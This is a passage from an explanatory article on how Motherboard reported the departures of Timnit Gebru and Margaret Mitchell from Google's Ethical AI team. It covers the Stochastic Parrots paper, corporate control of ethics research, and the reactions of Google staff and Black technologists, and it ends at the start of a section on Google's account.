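# Motherboard's reporting on the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from Google

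## What happened at Google and what Motherboard published

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the harm AI systems can do. A dispute with Google began over a paper Gebru had written with colleagues about large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. She left at the start of December 2020, and Google dismissed Mitchell eleven weeks later, in February 2021.

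Motherboard, the technology section of the news and culture site VICE, began covering the affair the day after Gebru's departure. Its writers presented the affair as an example of a company controlling the ethics research it pays for, and of how Google treats Black women and staff who dissent.

### The two researchers and their team

Mitchell founded the team and then brought in Gebru. She described how in a 2018 interview, which the reporter later recalled in The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*. Google's public relations staff had arranged the interview after he told them he was writing a book about AI. At the time, the company was glad to show the team to outsiders.

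The team's work also went into Google products. The New Republic mentions a tool for reducing bias in machine-learning models and an app that recognised celebrities' faces.

Gebru was the better known of the two outside the company. Her earlier research had helped reveal racial bias in facial recognition software. She was also one of very few Black women at Google Research (MIT Technology Review, 2020), which is partly why her departure became a story about race as well as research.

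### The Stochastic Parrots paper

The paper appeared in 2021 as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic" means random, and the parrot stands for a system that produces likely strings of words without reference to their meaning. Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru told Bloomberg she had six co-authors, four of them at Google. The group also included researchers from the University of Washington.

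The paper was mainly about the size of language models, and its abstract includes the question "How big is too big?" Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Google built its own model, BERT, in 2018 and later put it into its search engine. Schwab (2021) reported in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* that by the time of the dispute, such models played a part in almost every English query on Google.

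One of their reasons for asking was that a model that learns by predicting text also learns the prejudices in that text and can repeat them. Schwab lists racial, gender and Western bias among the biases the paper covered. Collecting more text does not fix this if the new text has the same biases.

Training also uses a great deal of computing power, and therefore electricity. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" counts the resulting carbon emissions as a drawback of building ever larger models.

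"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that nobody can read through a dataset of that size, so nobody can be sure what a model has picked up from it, and faults are hard to find and remove. VICE, whose technology section obtained a copy of the paper before publication, described this as a warning that the models were becoming too inscrutable to correct.

Finally, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" objected that much research went into models that manipulate and mimic language instead of understanding it. Fluent output can hide the difference, because readers tend to assume that a well-formed paragraph has a meaning behind it. The paper urged people to see the success of language models in context, with less hype, and expressed hope for research that did not need larger models.

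The paper's view of what such models can do dates from 2021, and they have become far more capable since. That has no bearing on whether they absorb bias or how much electricity they use.

### The sequence of events

Google requires its researchers to get approval before they submit a paper to an outside venue, a step known as internal publication review. Gebru submitted the paper for review on 7 October 2020 and received approval the next day, according to VICE. She hoped to present it at a computer science conference the following March.

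In November, Google ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes a last-minute video meeting at which Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, gave her the order. Gebru could either retract the paper or remove her own name and those of the other Google authors. She later wrote to colleagues that the deadline was 27 November, in an email that the newsletter Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

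Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google met certain conditions, including openness about how the internal review had gone. If Google refused, she would agree on a departure date with the company. She also emailed a complaint to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list.

Gebru's employment at Google ended on 2 December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. A petition supporting her soon circulated inside and outside the company.

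Mitchell continued to lead the team for some weeks. On 19 January 2021 Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had cut off Mitchell's access to the corporate network. Fortune (2021) reported that Google had told Mitchell to expect this to last "at least a few days". Google was examining her use of company files and email, and she was still locked out when it dismissed her a month later.

On Thursday 18 February, Google announced that it was reorganising its AI ethics work. Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, took charge of the new Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise (Engadget, *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*, 2021).

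Google fired Mitchell on Friday 19 February. "I'm fired," she wrote on Twitter, in a post reproduced in Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). The same day, Google told staff that it had finished investigating Gebru's exit, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), but it did not release the findings.

Accounts differ on whether Google reorganised the team before or after it dismissed Mitchell. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* places the reorganisation after both researchers had gone. The days given in Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021) place it one day before Mitchell's dismissal, and Engadget gives the same order. So Google had already chosen someone else to lead this work when it dismissed Mitchell, who founded the team.

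### Motherboard, then and now

Vice Media first ran Motherboard as a separate website. In May 2019 it merged Motherboard and several sister sites into the main VICE site as sections. Motherboard had its own name and editors within VICE when it covered Google in 2020 and 2021.

Vice Media, which owned Motherboard, filed for bankruptcy in May 2023, and a group of investors led by Fortress Investment Group bought it for $350 million. Motherboard's top two editors, Jason Koebler and Emanuel Maiberg, left after the sale. Three weeks later, in August 2023, they and other former Motherboard staff launched the technology news site 404 Media, The Daily Beast reported. Its reporters own the site, which is the closest thing Motherboard has to a successor.

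In February 2024, Vice Media's chief executive, Bruce Dixon, told staff that the company would lay off several hundred people and stop publishing on the VICE site, according to Fortune (2024). Within three months the plan had changed, and Axios' *Vice Media partners with Savage Ventures to relaunch digital brands* (2024) reported a joint venture to revive the site and bring back brands including Motherboard.

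The site returned, and in September 2026 it was carrying technology and games news, including a report on the sale of a games database, *SteamDB Sold to Nexus Mods, Sparking Monetization Concerns* (Koepp, 2026). Its main menu then still had the old section names Munchies (food) and Waypoint (games) but not Motherboard, and technology was listed under "Tech".

### The four articles

Motherboard published four pieces that deal with the affair or draw on it:

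- A news report of 3 December 2020, VICE's *AI Ethicists Are Outraged After Google Fired a Respected Black Researcher*. The writer worked mainly from public posts: Gebru's own tweets, including one that quoted Google's email to her, and the tweets of other researchers and Google employees. The closing paragraphs turn to a different case, in which the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency for labour disputes, had just accused Google of illegally firing two other workers.
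- An analysis from the week of 7 December 2020, with a headline about the limits of having "a Seat at the Table". For this piece VICE had the unpublished paper. It also drew on a letter from Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group behind the 2018 walkouts at Google, and on interviews with two outside critics of the company.
- A feature from about January 2021, *Google Has 'Shattered' Its Pipeline To Black Talent*. Here VICE interviewed Black women in the technology industry, computer science teachers at historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), and diversity consultants. The subject is hiring and promotion at Google, and the Stochastic Parrots paper hardly comes into it.
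- A film review from April 2021, VICE's *'Coded Bias' Is the Most Important Film About AI You Can Watch*. The film is a documentary about bias in algorithms, in which Gebru appears. The reviewer writes in the first person and uses the events at Google to argue that the film stops short of the real problem, which the reviewer takes to be the institutions that build these systems.

The dates of the feature and the review need some explanation. The feature's other main case is the dismissal of April Christina Curley, a Google recruiter. She made her accusations public on 21 December 2020, in posts reproduced by Recruiting News Network. The feature refers to "last December" and to a "newly formed" union at Google's parent company, Alphabet, which staff announced in January 2021. The review came out in the week the film reached Netflix and was online by 8 April, when a University of Maryland,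 Baltimore County notice, *Coded Bias* (2021), quoted it.

Only the report of 3 December is ordinary news coverage, and its author had less than a day to write it. The analysis and the review each argue a case. The feature is reported at greater length, but nearly all of its interviewees were critical of Google. Google did not immediately respond to Motherboard about Gebru in December. For the feature, it declined an interview and sent a statement about Curley that it had already issued. Gebru and Curley did not respond to interview requests for the feature, so its material from them comes from their public statements.

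### How little of it concerns Mitchell

None of the four articles names Mitchell. For the first three, the main reason is timing. Both December pieces came out before Google had acted against her, and the feature almost certainly predates her dismissal.

The review appeared more than six weeks after Mitchell had left Google, so timing does not explain why it covers her only in passing, with a reference to the firings of Gebru "and others" and a similar one to "other prominent AI ethics researchers".

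The "two recent firings" in the feature's subheading are those of Gebru and Curley, though a reader who knows the story will probably think of Gebru and Mitchell. Curley had worked on recruitment from HBCUs and had no part in the dispute over the paper. By her own account, she lost her job in September 2020, before that dispute began.

VICE's index of its articles about Gebru, *Timnit Gebru*, does not list a separate Motherboard article on Mitchell's dismissal. One may still exist, because the index is incomplete. It lists the analysis, the feature, the review and a later piece about a Google language model that explains jokes, but it omits the report of 3 December.

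The details of Mitchell's case therefore have to come from other outlets, mainly Axios, Bloomberg News and Fortune. Motherboard bases its argument about research on what happened to Gebru, and its argument about race on what happened to Gebru and Curley.

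## Motherboard's case that companies control the ethics research they pay for

Motherboard made this case in its December 2020 analysis, "Seat at the Table", and broadened it four months later in its "Coded Bias" review. Its central point is that Google had a conflict of interest, because it made money from large language models, paid researchers to study the harm such models could do, and decided what those researchers could publish.

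### The argument step by step

The "Seat at the Table" article starts with the Stochastic Parrots paper, which was still unpublished when VICE obtained a copy. Hao (2020) had already described the paper for MIT Technology Review on 4 December, in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. Having a copy let Motherboard's writer work from the text itself and let Audrey Beard, an outside researcher, read it before commenting.

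The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Google built BERT in 2018 and later put it into Search.
2. Search brought in $26.3 billion in the latest quarter.
3. The paper warned that models of this kind carry serious risks, and it encouraged research that did not need ever larger ones.
4. Acting on the paper could therefore cost Google money.
5. Google also controlled what its researchers published, as its order to Gebru showed.

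This can happen even if everyone at Google is honest. An executive who sincerely believes in large language models will find faults more easily in a paper that criticises them than in one that praises them. If that executive also makes the final decision on publication, the company's published ethics research will be more favourable to its products than it should be, and outsiders will not know what is missing.

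The fourth step is the weakest. The writer asks whether following such a paper would force Google to give up profits for smaller, less harmful models. The $26.3 billion can't settle the question because it is everything Search earned in the quarter, and Search was very profitable before BERT existed. The figure gives an idea of how much Google had at stake in Search, but VICE doesn't estimate how much changing models would have cost.

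### What Whittaker and Beard added

Meredith Whittaker was then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a centre at New York University that studies the social effects of AI. She told Motherboard there was "no question" that Google had used research censorship to retaliate against Gebru. She argued that Google did this because large language models were among the more profitable kinds of AI, and it wanted to keep earning from them without the deep changes that listening to Gebru would have required.

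She also said that, "whatever was going on in this specific case", companies "can spike any research they want" and punish researchers whose conclusions they find inconvenient. She asked why the public should trust such companies to produce knowledge about technologies that affect everyday life.

The article identifies Whittaker only by her post at AI Now and leaves out her history with Google. She had worked there for more than a decade, was a core organiser of the 2018 walkouts, and left in July 2019. In April 2019, when she was accusing Google of retaliating against her, VentureBeat described her as a whistleblower. The article also relies on a letter from Google Walkout for Real Change, so two of its main sources come from the same movement. Whittaker was not a neutral expert, though that does not make her wrong, and she knew the company better than most outside critics did. She had made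 up her mind by the day after Gebru's departure, when Fortune quoted her calling Google's conduct "retaliation".

Beard, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the Coalition for Critical Technology, explained why the field favours large models. Researchers judge each other's work by performance on narrow technical problems because that is quick and easy to measure. They have also become good at turning such results into products. Big models need a lot of computing power, which Google sells through its cloud business to people who build apps but don't have their own computers to run them. So Google can gain from large models both through its own products and through the computing it rents out.

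*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence for what Beard says about performance. It cites a survey of papers from three AI conferences in 2018 and 2019. Most of the papers sampled offered better accuracy alone as their main contribution, and none offered better efficiency. The paper also cites an estimate that a gain of 0.1 on a standard score for English-to-German translation cost about $150,000 in extra computing.

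Few university groups can spend that much. This helps explain another of VICE's points, that researchers increasingly depend on companies to help them choose their questions and pursue the answers.

### The comparison with the gig economy

VICE compares this dependence with the gig economy, where companies hold data about the drivers and riders who rely on them and refuse to share it. When these companies do release data, they either publish what makes them look good or share a selection confidentially with researchers they choose, whose work other scholars cannot properly check. VICE adds that the results usually support the company's talking points, though it gives no example.

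The comparison holds for what the public sees, which in both cases is what the company chooses to show. But the companies exercise control at different stages. A gig company withholds data, so critical research may never begin. Gebru and her co-authors worked largely from published studies and did not need Google's private data. Google intervened at the end, over publication.

Even there, Google's control was incomplete, because some of the authors worked elsewhere. The paper came out in March 2021 with four names on it. According to the acknowledgements, seven people wrote it, but some were required by their employer to remove their names. One of the four names is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell. If all seven had worked at Google and wanted to keep their jobs, the company could probably have stopped the paper.

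### The proposed remedies

Whittaker suggested moving some of this research out of companies, either back into universities or into projects with more public or philanthropic money. For the research that stays inside, she wanted "research integrity standards" at Google and other companies to prevent them from turning it into propaganda. She did not think these measures would be enough, and said Google employees and academic researchers also needed to form unions to gain more power over their own work.

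Outside funding addresses the conflict of interest most directly, because the funder doesn't sell the product under study, but computing is expensive. Partly for this reason, one of the studies that Bender and colleagues cite urged governments to invest in shared computing for researchers. Integrity standards would be cheaper, but VICE does not explain who would write or enforce them. If Google enforced its own standards, the conflict of interest would largely remain.

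Michigan Public (2021) reported that the organisers of the Alphabet Workers Union had planned to launch it later in 2021 but moved the launch forward to January after Gebru's departure. In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute to be independent of the large technology companies.

### "Not their table"

The article's headline comes from Whittaker's explanation of why well-paid researchers need a union. Many of them, she said, identify more with their bosses than with other workers. They have "been invited to the table, but it's not their table". Their privileges last until they displease the people who make decisions. This is a reason to doubt that a company will behave better if it hires its critics into senior jobs.

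Gebru's account of November 2020 fits the description well. She led a team and had followed what she thought were the right steps. In the email that Platformer published, she wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. The published version thanks many people, including her manager, Samy Bengio. Even so, she got only about two and a half hours' notice of the November meeting with Kacholia, and nobody would tell her the subject before the meeting, where she learned that "it has been decided".

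Gebru later gave Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, an example of Google ignoring a warning from its own staff rather than blocking a paper. Two weeks before leaving the company, she had hired a colleague from Morocco. The colleague tried to tell people at work how the Moroccan government used social media to harass citizens and journalists, and described the imprisonment of friends, but nothing changed.

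### How the "Coded Bias" review widened the claim

The argument became much broader in April 2021 with Vice's review of a documentary, *‘Coded Bias’ Is the Most Important Film About AI You Can Watch Today*. The film follows Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who found that facial recognition systems had not been trained to recognise darker-skinned faces, and ends with her and others speaking at a hearing of the US Congress. The reviewer praises the film but finds this ending weak, because Congress has a long record of scolding technology executives with little result.

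The reviewer writes that the findings of the Stochastic Parrots paper "were a refutation of Google's core business model" and that senior leaders did not want to hear them. The reviewer adds that many people in AI ethics saw the firings as an example of "racial capitalism". Scholars use that term for the idea that capitalism depends on racial inequality. The reviewer uses it more specifically to mean that technology companies tolerate women of colour because their presence makes the company look diverse, and get rid of them when they challenge its leaders or the way it makes money.

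Whittaker wanted new funding, standards and unions. The reviewer, who makes a broader claim, wants to dismantle the "racist and capitalist institutions" that build these systems, and finds some hope in local campaigns that have persuaded cities to ban facial recognition. A reader could accept everything in the December article and still think this goes too far, because one dispute at one company cannot show how a whole economic system works.

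### What the paper says about Google's business

"Refutation" is the wrong word for "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots." Google's core business is selling advertising, most of it alongside search results, and the published paper does not discuss advertising or how Google earns its money. It asks researchers who work on language technology to weigh the environmental and financial costs before starting a project, to collect only as much data as they can document, and to imagine in advance how the project might fail.

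The paper touches on search in one place. Search engines can use a language model to add related terms to a person's query, and Bender and colleagues warn that bias in the model could then affect the results and reinforce stereotypes. This is a serious criticism of a component of Google's main product, but Google could respond to it and continue selling advertisements.

BERT was also small by the paper's standards. It had 340 million parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3, while Google's newer Switch-C had 1.57 trillion. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does criticise BERT directly, for example by citing a finding that it links phrases about disabled people with negative words. But the paper's objection to size applied mostly to the models Google and its competitors were building next. If Google had accepted the rule about documenting all training data, it would have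 had to change its research plans much more than its search engine.

The reviewer also quotes the paper's list of harms, which ends with "wrongful arrest", but omits the condition attached to it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says these harms could follow if people mistook a model's output for the words of someone accountable for them. In its example of an arrest, which did not involve Google, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

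Motherboard had overstated the point before. In the subheading of its 3 December report, it said that Gebru had told Google its business model was unethical. Other outlets reported different complaints. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google head of ethical AI fired over research paper* (2020), she asked Megan Kacholia to explain the order to retract and wanted more discussion of how Google had handled the paper. Metz and Wakabayashi (2020), who reviewed her email to colleagues for The New York Times, described her exasperation at Google's response to efforts to hire more people from minorities and to draw attention to bias in AI. Motherboard's subheading is a poor summary of these complaints, though a reader might conclude from them that Google's business was unethical.

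### Motive and power

Nobody quoted in the "Seat at the Table" article took part in Google's decision, and VICE cites no document giving the reason for it. It is therefore an inference that Google suppressed the paper because it criticised models the company profited from. Google did not immediately respond to Motherboard's request for comment, and the article gives its side only through public statements by Jeff Dean, its head of AI. Dean said elsewhere that the paper ignored too much relevant research.

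Google's financial interests were also mixed, because some of the paper's advice might have saved it money. Bender and colleagues note that running a model in a commercial product may cost far more over time than training it, so a model that uses less energy may be the better choice. By then Google was using language models on almost every English query and paying for the electricity.

Better evidence about motive came six months later, when a Google employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance increased as research got closer to search and advertising, which the employee described as the oldest and most powerful parts of the company. This supports Motherboard's inference, though it comes from one unnamed person and describes a general pattern.

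Whittaker's general claim does not depend on what happened to Gebru or on whether Dean was right that the paper was poor. It requires only that a company can suppress research, and Google plainly could, since it told its own employees to withdraw a paper or remove their names. Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that blocks weak papers from one that blocks inconvenient papers, because both publish only what they have approved. That is a good reason to be careful with a company's research on its own products.

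Motherboard makes a strong case that Google had the power to block its researchers' work, but a much weaker one about how often and why it used that power. Google had let the Ethical AI team publish awkward findings before. In 2019 Mitchell and two Google colleagues published a paper on unintended bias in language systems. Bender and colleagues cite it as evidence that Perspective, a comment-scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives higher toxicity scores to sentences that mention marginalised groups.

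### How other outlets framed the affair

Many people at the time suspected that Google was protecting its business. Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground* (2020) observed that company-backed research does not always suit the company's objectives. Kahn's *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this* (2020) reported that Gebru's departure had raised questions about whether Google was trying to conceal ethical concerns about an important technology.

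Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) has a headline as blunt as anything in Motherboard, but the article itself is more careful. It attributes the idea that the paper could have threatened Google's core business to "a number of critics" and describes Dean's objections in some detail. It also quotes Julien Cornebise, a former researcher at Google's sister company DeepMind, who said that some large technology companies support ethics work only while the good publicity outweighs the extra scrutiny.

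Fast Company came closest to Motherboard's general claim. Schwab (2021) argued in *AI has a Big Tech Problem* that a handful of companies dominate both the development and the criticism of AI. The article appeared in the spring, about three months after Whittaker had said much the same to Motherboard.

In December, Motherboard mainly added an argument about labour. It treated Gebru as an employee as well as a scientist, and so proposed unions as a remedy. Columbia Journalism Review did not, though it separately listed federal regulators' accusation that Google had illegally interfered with workplace organising. The New Republic took up the labour theme after Mitchell's dismissal, quoting a call from Google Walkout for Real Change for "organized workers" to hold the company to account. But it concluded that Google was beyond repair and that a real revolution in Silicon Valley would destroy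 Alphabet instead of rescuing it, which was closer to the view in the "Coded Bias" review.

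## How Motherboard reported the reaction of Google's staff and of Black technologists

Motherboard covered unions and race from the beginning, first in its news report of 3 December 2020 and then in its feature on hiring the following month. Both pieces rely heavily on people willing to criticise Google in public, few of whom still worked there.

### The report of 3 December

The headline called AI ethicists "outraged", and the writer quoted three named people who had posted about Gebru online. One of them, Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on the facial recognition study, wrote that boldness and honesty "wrapped in black womanhood" were "an affront to those who would rather see us cower". Another, Meredith Whittaker, wrote that Google could not "take ally credit" for supporting Black in AI, a group Gebru had co-founded, and then retaliate against one of its only Black women research scientists.

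Matthew Garrett, a security engineer, was the only one of the three who worked at Google. He wrote that he had criticised its leaders more than Gebru had, both inside and outside the company, and still had his job. He asked people to consider that when deciding whether Google treated minorities the same way as "cis white men".

Comparing two employees like this is a sensible way to look for discrimination, but these two differed in more than race and sex. Gebru managed a team, and she had told Google she would leave unless it met her conditions. Nothing in Garrett's post suggests that he had done anything similar.

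VICE reported that members of the Ethical AI team, whom the writer did not name, had described Gebru as one of the best and most supportive managers they had worked with. The writer also noted that some Google employees used "more careful tones" than outsiders did.

### The complaint over Berland and Spiers

The report ends with the complaint that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) issued against Google on 2 December, the day Gebru left. The complaint covered Google's firing of Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers in 2019, and also accused the company of spying on employees. Both workers had objected to Google's use of IRI Consultants, a firm that advises companies on how to keep unions out. Berland had looked at other employees' calendars, and Spiers had written a pop-up message reminding colleagues who visited IRI's website that they had a right to organise. Google said both had broken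 its policies.

VICE first said, correctly, that the NLRB had "accused" Google. But further down, the writer said that the agency "found" Google's restrictions on viewing calendars illegal and "found" that Google had illegally fired Spiers. The writer may have picked up the word from Spiers, who used it in a statement quoted in the report.

An NLRB complaint is an accusation. According to the NLRB's *Investigate Charges*, agency staff investigate a worker's charge and, if they find enough evidence to support it, try to arrange a settlement. If that fails, the agency issues a complaint, and an administrative law judge then holds a hearing. So the complaint meant that government investigators thought Berland and Spiers had a good case, but no judge had yet heard Google's defence.

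KPBS's report on the same complaint, *Google Illegally Fired And Spied On Workers Who Tried To Organize* (2020), was more careful in its text. The reporter wrote "alleged" and included Google's reply that it was confident in its legal position. KPBS also mentioned, as Motherboard did not, that the complaint did not cover the firing of three other employees who had brought charges and had protested against Google's work with US Customs and Border Protection.

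No judge ever decided whether the firings were illegal. Berland reached a private settlement, which the NLRB approved in July 2021 (Fortune, 2021). The remaining case, which by then included the three other workers, went to trial that August but stalled when Google refused to hand over internal documents about its efforts to discourage unions. O'Brien (2022) reported in *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* that Google settled with six engineers, including Spiers, in March 2022.

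Motherboard was the first to report the settlement. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reported that the terms were confidential and that none of the four fired workers would get their jobs back. Spiers called the settlement about as much of a victory as the NLRB process could give, but added that "this is not what worker power looks like". Google said it was pleased to avoid years of legal proceedings and that it stood by its security policies.

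The judge who reviewed the withheld documents in the case quoted Google's director of employment law, who had described an internal campaign, Project Vivian, as a way to engage employees and "convince them that unions suck". This supports Motherboard's view that Google was hostile to organising, but it doesn't explain why Gebru lost her job. The only connection VICE drew between the two cases in December was that they fell on the same day.

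### The "Shattered" feature

Motherboard took the figures in its feature from Google's diversity reports. In 2014, less than 2 percent of Google's employees were Black. By the time of the feature, the share was 3.7 percent, and Black women made up 1.6 percent of all staff. Google's best year for hiring Black employees was 2019, when they made up 5.5 percent of new hires, many of them in non-technical jobs.

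The figures were low but rising. Black people made up 5.5 percent of new hires and 3.7 percent of staff, so their share of staff would grow unless they left much faster than others. VICE gives no figures for departures, although the feature is largely about Black women losing their jobs. The better evidence for a "ceiling" is that Black women held only 1.1 percent of leadership positions, about a third less than their share of the workforce.

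Curley, the recruiter whose dismissal the feature covers, joined Google in 2014. She said Google fired her for speaking up about racism in its hiring. She also said the company had never hired an HBCU graduate for a technical job before she arrived, and that she had since overseen the recruitment of more than 300 Black and brown HBCU graduates as engineers.

Teachers at several HBCUs confirmed to Motherboard that none of their students had gone to work at Google before Curley began her outreach. Gloria Washington, a computer science professor at Howard University, credited Curley for any Black student who had "got their foot in the door". None of them could say why Google had fired her, though. Google replied that it had a large team recruiting from under-represented groups and disagreed with Curley's description of her termination. It would not comment on her individual claims.

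Within hours of Curley's posts, HBCU 20x20, a network for graduates of historically Black colleges and universities, cancelled its partnership with Google. The network's founder, Nicole Tinson, wrote that it did not encourage people to work or intern at Google.

The headline came from Brandeis Marshall, who runs DataedX, a data skills training company. She told VICE that Google had put a machete at the beginning of its pipeline and another at the end, and had "completely shattered it". She was presumably referring to Curley, who recruited graduates, and Gebru, who showed how far a Black woman could rise. Marshall said the young Black women she worked with might intern at Google but did not want to apply for full-time jobs there.

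Y-Vonne Hutchinson, the head of the diversity consultancy ReadySet, thought Google was deliberately warning its staff that it would fire anyone who complained too loudly about racism or sexual harassment. She wanted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination complaints, to investigate both firings.

Leslie Miley, a former engineering director at Google, left because of how the company treated him and other Black employees. He told Motherboard that companies faced no consequences for such treatment "because people don't leave". He would not ask a person of colour who had suffered discrimination to turn down Google's money, but he thought white people had the "safety net" to do so.

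Chewy Shaw, executive vice president of the Alphabet Workers Union, said Black women had "no reason to trust" Alphabet's executives. The union planned to reserve places for minority groups on its steering committee and to hold the human resources department responsible for how it treated them. Whittaker had told Motherboard in December that she recommended unions, mainly to protect researchers, and Shaw applied the idea to discrimination.

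Rhonda Allen, who ran /dev/color, a nonprofit for Black software engineers, was more cautious. She said the group had to respect its members' good experiences as well as their bad ones while keeping its partnerships with technology companies, but she still thought Google must do better. Her comments suggest that "shattered" is too final a word, since other organisations were still trying to work with the industry.

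Motherboard could not have shown in January 2021 that the pipeline had broken, because it was too early for figures on applications or hiring after the two women left. The word still spread, and by March VentureBeat was reporting that critics said the affair may have "shattered" Google's pipeline of Black talent.

### Curley's lawsuit

Curley sued Google in 2022, and other former employees joined her. They alleged that Google steered Black workers into lower-level, lower-paid jobs, and that hiring managers rejected Black candidates as not "Googly" enough. The case became a class action, and Google agreed to pay $50 million. Atlanta Black Star's *‘Your People Are Not Welcome Here’* (2025) reported that the settlement would benefit about 4,000 workers in California and New York. That averages roughly $12,500 each before legal costs.

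A federal court gave final approval in May 2026, with Curley as one of three class representatives, according to Ben Crump Law (2026), the firm of one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. Newsday reported that Google did not admit liability and said it strongly disagreed with the allegations.

The lawsuit makes the feature more credible because it shows that others shared Curley's complaints about hiring and pay. It does not establish why Google fired her. As in the NLRB case, Google settled before any court had ruled on whether it broke the law.

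### How the petition grew

Motherboard also used the petition supporting Gebru as a measure of opinion inside Google. *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) gave an early count of more than 1,400 signatures by the morning of 4 December, nearly 600 of them from people at Google.

| When | Google employees | Other supporters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
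| 4 December | nearly 600 | more than 800 | Kahn |
| About a week after Gebru's departure | more than 1,200 | more than 1,500 | Columbia Journalism Review |
| Week of 7 December | 2,040 | 2,658 | Vice |
| 15 December | more than 2,600 | 4,300 | MIT Technology Review |

The second and third rows cover roughly the same days, so the lower number probably comes from an earlier count. Even so, the number of signatures from Google employees more than quadrupled in eleven days.

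That is a lot of people to criticise their employer openly, but they made up only around 2 percent of Alphabet's workforce, which was about 135,000 at the end of 2020. The petition also doesn't show what the other employees thought. Some will have disagreed with it, and others may have agreed but worried about their jobs.

### What Gebru's colleagues did next

The Ethical AI team gave a much clearer statement of its views on 16 December. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, sent a list of demands on its behalf to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other managers. Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, reported the main ones:

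- Google should offer Gebru a return to the company at a higher level.
- Megan Kacholia, the vice president who had ordered the paper's withdrawal, should no longer be in the team's reporting chain.
- Kacholia and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, should apologise to Gebru.
- Google should commit itself publicly to academic integrity and train its managers in racial literacy.

"We have lost trust in her as a leader," the team wrote of Kacholia, adding that their research must be able to contest Google's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas". This confirms Motherboard's reporting on the team's loyalty to Gebru and shows that her colleagues shared Motherboard's concern about commercial pressure. VICE did not mention the team's demands in the January feature, although they were better evidence of how Google's staff felt than anything its interviewees said.

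When Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January, the Alphabet Workers Union immediately took her side. *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021), dated 20 January, described her suspension and Gebru's firing together as "an attack on the people who are trying to make Google's technology more ethical". The union took this position "regardless of the outcome" of Google's investigation. Mitchell and many others on her team were union members, so the union's and the team's statements shouldn't count as two independent judgements of Google's conduct.

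Two employees resigned over the affair. David Baker, an engineering director who worked on user safety, left on 19 January after 16 years. KTVZ's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru’s exit* quoted his letter, in which he wrote that Gebru's departure had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler". Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, left at the start of February and blamed Google's mistreatment of both Gebru and Curley, NDTV reported. Motherboard had connected the same two cases. Miley had complained that people with secure careers never do what Baker and Kannan did, though two resignations did little harm to a company of Google's size.

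Simonite reported that Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, sent colleagues a long email about changes that company lawyers had made to another paper on large language models. He compared the lawyers' intervention to "Big Brother stepping in".

### Staff who were less sympathetic

Motherboard reported in December that Google employees who had worked with Gebru sided with her. Others at the company were more critical. One researcher, who was not authorised to speak to the press, told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm".

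The researcher gave an example from the summer of 2020. A colleague had praised a new text-generating system on an internal mailing list, and Gebru warned in reply that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. When others ignored her comment, she accused them of a common and toxic pattern, and a heated argument followed. The researcher thought such episodes led some people to avoid her or certain technical subjects. Gebru agreed that the argument became heated but said it was productive because it forced people to pay attention to what she and other women had experienced.

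Blavity also mentioned current Google employees who disliked seeing her accusations on Twitter. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reported that some researchers in other responsible-AI groups, who declined to be quoted, were more optimistic about their future at Google than the Ethical AI team was.

None of these people publicly defended Google's decision. Simonite found that even employees who thought Gebru had behaved badly for a corporate researcher considered the company's response "ham-handed". Her critics may have kept quiet for fear of an argument about race, and some of her supporters for fear of losing their jobs. Motherboard relied on public posts in December, so it would have missed both groups.

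An internal poll is more useful here because it included people who never posted anything. Google asks employees to rate their managers, and Bloomberg saw Dean's 2021 results. His approval on diversity and inclusion had fallen by 27 percentage points in a year, to 62 percent. Gebru's departure was probably a large part of the reason, though the poll did not isolate its effect. The fall suggests the anger Motherboard described had spread well beyond the Ethical AI team, but most respondents still approved of Dean.

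## Google's account and the points in dispute

Google made its main public case about Gebru in an email Jeff Dean sent to staff the morning after she left. Platformer published it alongside Gebru's email, and Dean soon posted it online himself.

### Google's case

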